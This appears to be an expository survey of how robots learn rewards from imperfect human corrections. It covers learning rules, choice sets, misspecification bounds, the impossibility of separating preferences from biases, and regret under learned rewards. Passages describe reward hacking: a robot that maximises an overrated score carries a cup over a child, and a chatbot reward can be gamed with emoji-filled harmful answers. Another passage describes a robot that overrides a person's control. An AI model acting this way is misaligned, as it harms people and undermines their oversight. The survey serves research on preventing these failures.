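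The limit gets tighter as the robot learns. When the error is down to 0.1, any update above 0.4 increases the error. Someone whose pushes vary by a fixed amount can therefore bring the estimate close to θ*, but further pushes will keep it moving around θ* without settling there.

Mehta and colleagues say that shrinking the error is sufficient for convergence, but the error can shrink at every step without approaching zero if the reductions become too small. Suppose the updates are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, because the person pushes half as hard each time. With a step size of 0.5, the error goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and never gets below 0.5. Lyapunov's theorem, which they rely on, rules this out if the update is a fixed, continuous function of the error, but here the update also depends on what the person does. The error would converge to zero if each push removed at least a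 fixed share of what remained, such as a tenth.

This gap matters less in practice because people give only a few corrections, and what counts is the error left after the last one. A bigger difficulty is that the robot can't check the condition while learning, because it contains θ*. StROL ("stabilized and robust online learning") deals with this by training in advance. The designer supplies a prior over what people are likely to want and a model of how they push. The computer draws many values of θ* from the prior, simulates imperfect pushes for each, and trains a neural network to add a correction to the original update. The training minimises the total of the left side of the second inequality across these pushes, so some pushes can still increase the error.

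The correction effectively pulls the estimate towards preferences the designer expected. In one example, a robot must learn whether to carry a cup straight over a laptop or around it. Under the original rule, two similar pushes could teach it opposite things. After training, one broad range of pushes teaches it to avoid the laptop, and the opposite range teaches it to ignore it.

### Simulated drivers, simulated teachers and real people

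In the first simulation, a robot car drove ahead of 250 human drivers, one at a time, and had to learn whether each would change lanes and overtake or stay behind. When the drivers behaved much as they had in training, StROL estimated their preferences significantly more accurately than every alternative, including the plain update and the method of Bobu and colleagues. With noisier and more biased drivers, StROL did about as well as those two. The researchers measured the error in θ rather than collisions, although they note that a wrong estimate could cause a collision.

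In the second, 100 simulated people each used five corrections to teach an arm to reach for one of two objects and avoid the other. StROL had significantly lower regret than the alternatives, even when the pushes were more random than in training. But this advantage depended on the designer knowing roughly what people would want. When the designer's prior was wrong, StROL's regret was not significantly different from that of the plain update, Bobu and colleagues' method, or a rule that changes only one parameter at a time.

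Mehta and colleagues also had 12 people teach a real arm to carry a cup past a plate and a pitcher in three tasks. The prior included the preferences for two of them. Averaged over all three, StROL led to lower regret and less correction time than the two other methods they tested. With those methods, some people pushed the arm for a long time without success, and others gave up after a few corrections.

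The designer has to limit the size of the learned correction. Mehta and colleagues warn that without a limit, it could override the original rule and stop people from teaching any preference the designer hadn't expected. A learning rule that is robust to mistakes can also ignore a deliberate but unusual request.

Low regret in these experiments means that the path the arm had learned by the end scored almost as well as the ideal path. It doesn't measure how the arm moved while people were still correcting it, when an estimate that swings back and forth could bring a cup of hot coffee close to someone's face. The score also covers only the features in the experimenters' reward function, so a path that hits a child at the table can have zero regret if the function has no term for the child.

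Rare accidents would be hard to detect in any case, because twelve people doing three tasks each gives only 36 trials per method. Even if no trial had ended in an accident, a true accident rate of 8% would still be consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level.

### What the person could have done

Every method so far interprets an action by comparing it with alternatives, so the robot also needs to know which alternatives the person had, called their *choice set*. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone who steers an assistive arm with a joystick and wants it to carry coffee upright. They find the controls so difficult that even their best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. If the robot assumes they could have spilled none, it will infer that they wanted to spill it.

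In this invented version, a robot weighs two hypotheses, that the person wants the coffee upright and that the person wants it spilled. It starts by treating them as equally likely, and β is 1. Each 25% spilled loses 1 point under the first hypothesis and earns 1 point under the second. The person can actually spill only 75% or 100%, and spills 75%.

| Spills the robot believes were possible | Odds after one demonstration |
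|---|---|
| 75% or 100% (correct) | 2.7 to 1 for upright |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 7.4 to 1 for spilling |
| 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% | 20 to 1 for spilling |
| only 75% | even |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version for people who always choose their best available option. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates what a person can do becomes certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates the person's abilities learns nothing. They therefore recommend underestimating. Their robot compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, such as the same motion with some joystick commands left out. In a study with ten people whose controls kept them from showing what they wanted, this robot learned a reward closer to the true one and had lower regret than a robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything.

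*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* gives nearly the opposite advice, to err towards a large choice set. In its simulated grid worlds, when the person could demonstrate the best option, a set that was too large did slightly better on average than the correct one. When the person could not, a set that was too large led to an average regret of 0.23. The average rose to 2.06 when the robot's set also left out some options the person had, and one case reached almost 25.

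The table suggests a way to reconcile the two recommendations. Adding the 100% spill to the third row's list lowers the odds for the wrong answer from 20:1 to 7.4:1, because the robot can now take into account that the person avoided something worse. Removing the spills below 75%, which the person couldn't achieve, then reverses the conclusion. So the robot's list should include worse outcomes the person could have caused, but not better ones they couldn't achieve. That requires knowing what the particular person can do, and people with disabilities differ greatly in how well they can control an arm.

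The same error can undermine Bobu and colleagues' test, which compares each push with the most efficient one. Someone in a wheelchair may be unable to reach over the arm and press straight down, so they push it from the side. The robot would measure the push as inefficient, estimate a low β and learn little, even though it has the right feature and the person made the best push they could.

### Getting better evidence

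Even a perfectly executed push can be ambiguous. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The paper builds on an earlier method for teaching a robot a missing feature, in which a person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to places where it is weak. A neural network learns the feature from these movements.

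Ngui and colleagues let the person move the laptop instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion hasn't changed, only the moved object can explain the correction. In a test with a cup next to the laptop, none of their models could learn from arm movements alone that the laptop was the relevant object. When the researchers moved the laptop, one model learned a feature close to the true one. The researchers produced all the corrections themselves and haven't yet tested the method with users.

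The moment when someone steps in is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a real robot arm. One model was based on the assumption that the person sees the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until they intervene. It predicted the time until the intervention with an average error of about one second, and did better than models trained only on what people did after stepping in. A robot with such a forecast could slow down before anyone has to push it, though Wang and Fitzgerald didn't use the learned values to control a robot. The timing reflects the person's judgement of whether the robot is failing, which isn't always correct.

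A robot can also ask for new demonstrations. In the method that Merker and colleagues published in May 2026, it does so for features that varied widely in the first ones. The method gives each feature its own β, since a person may keep the cup upright reliably while paying little attention to the laptop. If β for the laptop is near zero, the robot can learn almost nothing from the demonstrations about the weight the person gives that feature, and it can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy with the cup.

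A language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then judges whether a remaining feature varies too much, using simulations where the demonstrator does or doesn't attend to it. When the robot learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes a high β for the feature it named and a low β for the others, and it assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

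In the user study, 12 people taught a real arm to carry a mug under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers had told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. They measured how much the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the robot's chosen paths, as a fraction of the reward range across all test paths. The reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it asked without comment and by 0.016 when it showed its path.

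The improvement is small, and much of it came from the different values of β. When the researchers treated all demonstrations alike, those given after an explanation also made the result worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special values of β in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. But those values are justified only if the person concentrated on the feature in question, and the robot has good reason to assume this only if it asked them to. People who watched the robot's path often misjudged which feature the robot had misunderstood.

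The explanations didn't significantly reduce the effort people reported, and only five of the 12 preferred them. Another five preferred to see the robot's path, and one of these said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path. The researchers made sure that the explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested how people respond to a correct question. A robot that asked about the wrong feature would still not know what it was missing.

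## Learning a landing site from people who fly badly

People can also mislead a robot because they misunderstand the machine they are controlling. In the computer game Lunar Lander, a player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. Players tend to misjudge gravity, so when the pad is off to one side, they often crash before reaching it. A learner that assumes they fly competently will infer that they were aiming nearer the middle.

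Hong and colleagues used this game in 2022 to study how wrong an inferred reward gets when the human model is only slightly wrong. The unknown θ is the pad's horizontal position, as a fraction of the screen's width, and the learner estimates it by maximum likelihood. The reward error is the squared distance between this estimate and the true position θ*. The model error is the KL divergence between the player's real behaviour and the model's predictions. They prove that a tiny model error can cause a huge reward error. They also prove that this can't happen if the behaviour meets a certain condition.

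### A tiny error in the wrong place

Their Theorem 2 concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as a throttle that can take any setting between 0 and 1. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the model error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that limit in every situation but whose θ* is far from the θ that the learner infers. The demonstrated actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take. The distance between the two values of θ is about half the greatest possible distance or more. The paper puts the squared error above half the largest squared distance, but its argument supports a quarter, and more than half is impossible when the estimate lies in the middle of a range.

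In a slightly adapted version of the paper's example, someone picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). The higher a person's θ, the higher the number they prefer. The learner assumes the person is noisily rational, sees them pick 0.99, and infers that θ is near 1.

The real person behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that if their θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than predicted to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.99. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, they still pick a number inside it less than once in a million choices, so the KL divergence is only about 0.00001. But if a person does pick such a number, a θ near 0 is by far the best explanation. The general proof puts a spike like this around every demonstrated action and makes the spikes narrow enough to meet the limit.

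So 0.99 is "most likely" only in that the probability density peaks there. Hong and colleagues consider the construction contrived, and more data would correct the error. Over the next thousand choices, this person's numbers would average about 0.42, whereas those of someone with θ near 1 would average about 0.58. The learner would then correctly infer a θ near 0.

### When a better model guarantees a better estimate

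Theorem 3 gives the reassuring result:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

π* is the person's real policy, π̃ is the learner's model of it, and the average on the right is over the situations s that the person encounters. The constant c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere by at least c.

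With unlimited data, the learner's chosen θ predicts the person's behaviour at least as well as θ* does. Its improvement over θ* can't exceed the model's KL divergence at θ*, because the divergence can't fall below zero. The curve bends by at least c, so a θ* at distance d from the learner's choice must predict worse by at least (c/2)d². Together, these give the bound that (c/2)d² is at most the KL divergence at θ*. This argument needs the curvature condition only for the learner's model, where a designer can check it. Hong and colleagues also require it of the person's real behaviour.

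In the earlier route example, let θ be the number of points by which the right route is better, anywhere from −1 to 1. The person's true value is 1, and the model predicts that they go left on 20% of trips. If they go left on 25% instead, the KL divergence is 0.007, and the theorem limits the error in θ to 0.22. The actual error is 0.21. If they go left out of habit on 70% of trips, the limit is 1.95 and the actual error is 1.61. This limit rules out almost nothing, because the error can't exceed 2 anyway.

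The guarantee also weakens when people may have strong preferences. If θ can range from −5 to 5, the factor 2/c rises from 6.5 to over 1,000. Someone with a strong preference nearly always takes the same route, so their behaviour hardly changes with θ.

Hong and colleagues explain the condition with an ice cream example. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make them switch to vanilla. More generally, an action that has become less attractive as θ increases must not become attractive again as θ increases further.

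The condition can fail even without any human bias. The paper gives a counterexample in which a person plans almost perfectly on a three-by-three grid. Going up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An everyday equivalent is a choice between a street with two cafés, worth θ and 10 − θ, and a street with one café worth 6. If someone takes the first street, θ is probably either low or high. The curve therefore has two peaks, and a small error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

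Discussing this work in the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) said that log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". The paper warns that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad estimate without knowing it.

### How much a false belief can matter

To use Theorem 3, a designer needs to know the KL divergence, which is hard to measure. Hong and colleagues therefore derive a cap on it for people who are wrong about what their actions do:

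$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

|A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ is the discount factor (at 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value with every step of delay). Δ_P is the largest error in the person's beliefs, added up over all possible results of an action. Someone who thinks that a thruster works 95% of the time when it really works 90% of the time has a belief error of 0.1.

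With five actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a belief error of 0.1, the cap on the divergence is 2 × 5 × 1 ÷ 0.01 × 0.1 = 100. With these numbers, a noisily rational model never gives an action a probability much below e⁻²¹, so the divergence can't exceed about 21 however the person behaves, and a cap of 100 is useless. The cap rules anything out only when the belief error is below about 0.02, and guaranteeing a divergence as small as the 0.007 in the route example would require an error below 0.00001. The equivalent cap for short-sighted people is similarly loose, at 50 if the person's discount factor is 0.8 and the learner assumes 0.9.

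*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds how much value the person's behaviour loses, compared with the behaviour the learner expects, when β is wrong. The bound grows with the square of the relative error in β, so a 10% error counts for one twenty-fifth as much as a 50% error. The underlying theory requires that a reward close to the true one explain the person's behaviour in every environment. The person with the habit doesn't meet this requirement, because the reward that best explains their trips is the reverse of their real preference.

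### Simulated mistakes and ten real players

The caps allow for the worst case, so Hong and colleagues also measured the errors directly. They began with three eight-by-four gridworlds. A goal worth 3 points lay beyond patches of lava, a waypoint worth 1 point lay closer, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal.

Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the goal regardless of the lava. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. In both cases, the reward error grew with the KL divergence and was small when the divergence was small. The researchers calculated exactly how often each person would visit each square, so these results contain no sampling error.

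The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander with continuous controls. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed, and others had only partly learned to fly.

For the test with real people, the researchers recorded flights by ten players, pooled them, and trained a single policy to imitate them. This policy stood in for the true human behaviour. The learner's model acted like this policy with some probability and like a near-perfect pilot otherwise. As that probability rose, the model error and the reward error both fell, and a small model error never led to a large reward error.

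This is encouraging, but the mixture improves the model in every situation at once, whereas a designer will usually correct one mistake, such as the one about gravity, and leave others in place. Pooling can also hide individual biases, because players who fall short and players who overshoot look accurate on average. Every experiment involved inferring a single number, but a household robot has many weights to learn. Even with an estimate close to θ*, the spacecraft can land beside the pad.

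### Why behaviour alone can't reveal preferences

If a better model of a person helps a robot infer their reward more accurately, the robot might try to learn that model too. Knowing someone's bias can even make their behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality*, two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the robot can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

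But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot can't learn both a person's preferences and their biases from behaviour alone. They use *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases. A planner and a reward function explain a person if together they produce that person's policy. The proof assumes the robot already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observations can't help.

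Suppose a pilot always comes down short of the pad. All of these explanations predict exactly the same flights:

| What the pilot wants | How the pilot chooses actions |
|---|---|
| To land on the pad | Plans well but misjudges gravity |
| To come down short of the pad | Plans perfectly |
| Nothing at all | Flies this way whatever they want |
| 1 point for each action they actually take, 0 for any other | Takes the action that scores highest right now |
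| −1 point for each action they actually take, 0 for any other | Takes the action that scores lowest right now |
| To stay off the pad | Misjudges gravity and plans for the opposite of what they want |

Any way of flying could come from a pilot who would fly that way regardless of what they wanted, so every reward function fits every behaviour. Whatever policy a robot follows, at least one of these reward functions gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

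Armstrong and Mindermann show that the strange explanations, which most people would reject as needlessly complicated, are among the simplest possible when complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Running any planner and reward function that explain the pilot produces the pilot's policy, so their program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The explanation in which the pilot wants nothing adds only a line or two to that program, as do those in which the pilot scores points for what they do anyway.

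The true explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture, and the whole argument excludes programming languages designed to make one particular explanation short. But even if the true explanation were the simplest, reversing both the reward and the planner would add only two minus signs to the program and produce a rival explanation in which the person wants the exact opposite.

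In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a poker hand that loses only if Bob has the last two tens. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call is consistent with either of these two exactly opposite reward functions.

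In real life, an observer could watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but would still have to assume that she is trying to get what she wants. People often make such assumptions about each other, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* that they can't have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour.

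Armstrong and Mindermann also warn about a robot that gets the preferences right. If it can influence how people behave, it can gain reward by making an irrational person act more rationally, whether or not the person agrees. Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot serving an irrational person shouldn't always obey. Armstrong and Mindermann add that such a robot would take control away from the person. They note that their mathematics doesn't yet include self-determination, so it has no penalty for taking that control.

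### Learning how people make mistakes

Later methods avoid the impossibility result by adding assumptions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that people act almost optimally given what they believe about the controls and the physics. The first step is to observe people pursuing known goals and infer the beliefs that would make their actions sensible. One goal isn't enough, because a belief that every action leads to the pad could explain any flight. With several pads, the same beliefs have to explain flights to different places.

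Twelve people played Lunar Lander with nine known pad positions. Their flying was best explained by beliefs that would suit a slower game with weaker forces, which fits the tendency to underestimate gravity. The computer then used these beliefs to work out where the player expected each command to take the spacecraft, and chose the action that would really take it there. With this help, players' rate of successful landings rose significantly and their crash rate fell significantly. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

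The study with players tested this assistance but not reward inference, which Reddy and colleagues tested only on simulated people who were confused about what the controls did. The computer inferred rewards accurately when it first learned these people's beliefs from tasks with known goals, but did much worse when it tried to learn beliefs and rewards together.

The method also assumes that people's beliefs stay the same, although players improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes share this assumption, and studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning.

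In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a person's whole planner instead of looking for one kind of false belief. They assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the robot knows what the person wanted in some of those tasks or the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to plan like an optimal agent and then adjusted it to the person.

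They tested this on simulated people in mazes. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were too confident or too cautious. They scored each method by the percentage of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn using the reward function the method inferred. The method with known rewards averaged 89.5%, and the method that assumed people were near-optimal averaged 86.4%. The same kind of network averaged 79.7% under an assumption of noisy rationality and 67.0% under an assumption of perfect rationality.

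When the researchers left out the initial training on optimal behaviour, the average fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted people's actions better. In new mazes, it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal simulated person's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the initial training. As Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead one to expect, one could not tell from its predictions that its reward function was worthless.

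Using a neural network also reduced the reward recovered. For an optimal person, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the two learning methods recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their conclusion holds for people who made no random errors, for whom the exact algorithm averaged about 96%. For people who did make random errors, the exact algorithm averaged only about 48%, far below both learning methods.

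In a newer approach, *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. If pilots always land short of the pad, the network can learn that the pad is farther out than where they land, without representing gravity. On Shah and colleagues' mazes, this method came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person.

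The method also worked with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. The demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal, with no picking up or placing. The arm covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% when it trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrations made no progress.

The method depends on people behaving the same way during training and use. A network that has learned to correct for beginners who fall short will place the pad too far out for an experienced pilot. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average of all rewards that fit the behaviour, weighted by their probability. That average equals the true reward only if the behaviour is enough to identify it. The method also needs a lot of labelled data. The arm's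 training set had 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 scored situations. When the scored situations didn't cover everything the arm might try, the learned reward sometimes had loopholes the arm could exploit.

The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires someone to set an upper limit on the reward each demonstrator could be losing. It doesn't require known rewards or a model of people's mistakes. The learner keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits.

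For example, two people both prefer the right route by 1 point. The first goes left out of habit on 70% of trips and so loses an average of 0.7 points per trip. The second goes left on 10% of trips and loses an average of 0.1. If the stated limits on these average losses are 0.7 and 0.1, the first person's behaviour is consistent with anything from right being better by 1 point to left being better by 2.3 points. The second person's behaviour rules out left being better by more than 0.11 points. Together, they leave a range from left being better by 0.11 points to right being better by 1 point, which is the true preference.

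Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy had a regret of 0.389 under the inferred reward. With 20 demonstrators, the regret fell to 0.043, although none was better than the first. A standard method that assumes noisy rationality improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the most common behaviour as the most rewarding.

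The limits have to be correct, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that designers often won't know them. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. But limits that are too tight can exclude the true value. If the designer lowers the first person's limit from 0.7 to 0.5, the largest possible preference for right becomes 0.71 points, below the true value of 1. Further demonstrators can't bring the true value back into the range, because each one can only make the range smaller.

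## A nearly correct reward that produces bad behaviour

A robot has learned to score 1,000 ways of carrying a cup across a room. The true reward is 0.9 points for each of the 999 harmless paths and 0 for the one that passes the cup over a child's head. The learned reward is correct for the harmless paths but gives the dangerous one 1 point. If all the paths are equally common in the training data, the average error is 0.001. The robot takes the path with the highest score, so it carries the cup over the child's head on every trip.

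If the learned reward had instead been 1 point too low for one of the harmless paths, the average error would have been the same, but the robot would have taken another harmless path. Overestimates are more dangerous because a robot that searches for the highest score will find whatever its reward function overrates.

In the supervision game, convergence meant that the estimate was exactly θ* with a probability approaching one. Designers who train reward functions on data often settle for a weaker standard, a small average error on that data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that testing on fresh data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because the robot's own choices take it away from that data. A fresh sample of 1,000 paths would have a 37% chance of missing the dangerous one. The designer could instead train a policy on the learned reward and score it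 by the true one. That would expose the error here, but it takes a lot of computation, and a bad score could also come from poor planning.

### How small the average error has to be

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) worked out when a small average error is enough in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which Fluri summarises in a post on the forum LessWrong. They write D for the data distribution, meaning how often each combination of a situation s and an action a appears in the training data. A learned reward R̂ passes the test if its average error, as a share of the range of the true reward R, is at most ε:

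$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\max R-\min R}\right]\le \varepsilon$$

Regret is scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For a given ε and regret limit L, a data distribution is *safe* if, for every learned reward that passes the test, a robot that maximises that reward has regret below L. A single exception makes the distribution *unsafe*, however unlikely a learning algorithm is to produce that reward. "Safe" here covers only regret, not severe harm or the ability to stop the robot.

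Their first theorem is encouraging. If every combination of situation and action has some chance of appearing in the data, then a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. It is enough that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{\max J-\min J}{\max R-\min R}\cdot \min D\cdot L$$

where J is a policy's expected total reward, γ is the discount factor and min D is the share of the data that the rarest combination makes up. This condition is close to the best possible, since no valid bound of this form could be looser by more than a factor of √2.

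In the cup example, each choice stands alone, so the first two factors come to about 0.71. The rarest path makes up 0.001 of the data, so if the designer accepts a regret of up to 0.1, the average error must stay below 0.00007. The actual error, as a share of the range, is about 16 times that limit. With a million combinations of situation and action, which is few for a household robot, the limit is at most 0.00000007. The designer would need three million test examples to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a combination that makes up a millionth of the data.

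The results are worse when designers fix ε in advance, as they usually do. Suppose a policy has a regret of at least L and its steps make up less than ε of the data. A learned reward can then give each of those steps slightly more than the highest true reward and be right about everything else. Its average error still passes the test, but the bad policy is the best one under it. If there are at least 1/ε policies with a regret of at least L and no steps in common, no training data can be safe, because they can't all make up a large enough share of the data. For ε = 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough.

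Fluri and colleagues also found a set of linear inequalities that D satisfies if and only if it is safe. But calculating the inequalities requires the true reward, so nobody can use this test outside toy problems.

### What a penalty for unusual behaviour repairs

One common defence is *regularisation*, which penalises a policy for departing from a trusted reference policy. Developers of language models use the KL divergence as this penalty when they train on human preferences. The resulting policy takes each action with a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty.

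Suppose the reference policy picks each of the 1,000 paths equally often, and λ = 0.1. The robot then takes the dangerous path on 0.27% of trips instead of all of them, so the penalty almost eliminates the effect of the error. But if the learned reward gives that path 2 points instead of 1, the robot takes it on 98% of trips, even though the average error is still only 0.002.

Rare actions are more of a problem, even though the penalty on them is higher. As an action becomes rarer, the score it needs to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically, while its effect on the average error shrinks in direct proportion. If a dangerous path occurs once in a million trips, a score of about 2.3 is enough for the robot to take it half the time, and that score adds only 0.0000023 to the average error.

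Fluri and colleagues prove both parts of this in general. With full coverage and a small enough error, a regularised robot does better than its reference policy, as long as the reference policy can be improved on. But for any fixed ε and any penalty strength, the data are unsafe if they contain too little of what a worst possible policy would do. The same holds for the standard method of training language models on preferences. Their example is a chatbot whose training data include harmful answers in ordinary prose but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The learned reward can then give a harmful answer with emojis a high score while its average error barely changes.

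These are worst cases, and Fluri and colleagues call them only weak evidence about real systems, since neural networks often do better than the worst case. The structure of the reward function can also make errors easier to find. The coffee robot's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, so it can't be wrong about one path alone. If it has the wrong weight for passing over people, it will misjudge every path that does so, and a test is more likely to reveal the error. This helps only if the data contains enough such paths and the reward includes that feature at all.

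### When different rewards explain the same behaviour

Even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the person, several rewards may explain the person's behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward *partially identifiable* in that case, and compare this to people doing the same thing for different reasons.

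Suppose someone who carries a full cup across a wet floor spills it half the time. A clean crossing is worth 4 points to them, a spill −2 and staying put 0, so crossing is worth 1 point on average. Someone with the opposite tastes, who gains 4 points from a spill and loses 2 from a clean crossing, would also value crossing at 1 point. With β = 1, both cross 73% of the time, so no amount of watching will tell them apart.

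Then the floor dries, and only one cup in ten spills. Crossing is now worth 3.4 points to the first person and −1.4 to the second. A robot that served the first person but had learned the second person's reward would not carry cups across the dry floor, and would spill them on purpose if it could.

Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. It happens if and only if one can turn the first reward into the second by a combination of three changes:

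- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number
- *redistribution*, which changes the rewards for an action's possible results but not their average, as with the cups
- *potential shaping*, which pays out some reward earlier and takes it back later.

As an example of potential shaping, suppose a robot can go from a hall to a garden either directly or through the kitchen, with a discount factor of 0.9. Shaping adds 9 points for entering the kitchen and subtracts 10 for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. This cancels the gain, so the kitchen route is worth the same as it was without these changes.

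Redistribution and shaping are also the only changes that leave a noisily rational person's behaviour the same. With the right human model and unlimited data, a robot therefore learns to rank every policy correctly, but this guarantee covers only the environment where it watched the person. The two people rank every policy alike on the wet floor.

### A distance that limits regret

Euclidean distance between reward functions is a poor guide to what a robot will do. The coffee robot's true weights are −2 per metre and −3 for passing the laptop. Weights of −20 and −30 are 32 units away but produce the same choices. If the true weights were −0.02 and −0.03, weights of 0.02 and 0.03 would be only 0.07 units away but would reverse the ranking of paths.

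Skalse and colleagues therefore standardise the rewards before comparing them. The name STARC is short for "standardised reward comparison". In the version that Skalse and Abate use, the first step replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution. Dividing by its length then removes differences of scale. If s(R) is the result, the distance is

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\,\lVert s(R_1)-s(R_2)\rVert$$

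It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order.

For a one-off choice such as the cup example, the first step amounts to subtracting the average from all the scores. The dangerous path then scores far below the others, which are all equal, under the true reward, but slightly above them under the learned reward. Dividing each reward by its length makes the two exact opposites, so the STARC distance is 1, the maximum, although the average error was 0.001.

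A small STARC distance limits regret because a policy's expected reward is a simple sum. Let v be the list of how often a policy takes each possible step, with later steps discounted. Its expected total reward is then v · R. Shaping and redistribution change the totals of all policies by the same amount, so they don't affect comparisons. Now suppose the learned reward, standardised as s, favours policy 2 over policy 1. Under the true reward, standardised as s*, switching from policy 1 to policy 2 loses

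$$s^*\cdot(v_1-v_2)=(s^*-s)\cdot(v_1-v_2)+s\cdot(v_1-v_2)\le\lVert s^*-s\rVert\,\lVert v_1-v_2\rVert$$

The inequality holds because the term s · (v₁ − v₂) can't be positive when the learned reward favours policy 2. The factor ‖s* − s‖ is twice the STARC distance, and the other factor can't exceed √2/(1 − γ). So the most reward the robot can lose by following the learned reward goes to zero as the distance does, even when it switches from the truly best policy to the one that looks best.

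Skalse and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction. If the distance is large, following the learned reward loses a lot for some pair of policies. Any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. But the pair with the large loss needn't include the policy the robot would choose, so a robot can have a large STARC distance and still act perfectly. The constants in the bounds also depend on the environment, and a robot can't compute its distance from θ* because it doesn't know θ*. STARC is mainly useful for proving results about learning methods, or for testing them in simulations where the designer knows the true reward.

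### Which mistakes about people the robot can survive

Skalse and Abate use this distance to characterise which errors in the noisily rational model leave the learned reward within ε of the true one. This happens exactly when the real person, whatever their preferences, acts like a noisily rational person whose reward is within ε of the real person's. A wrong β only rescales the reward, so the distance is zero, while the habit of going left produces the maximum distance of 1.

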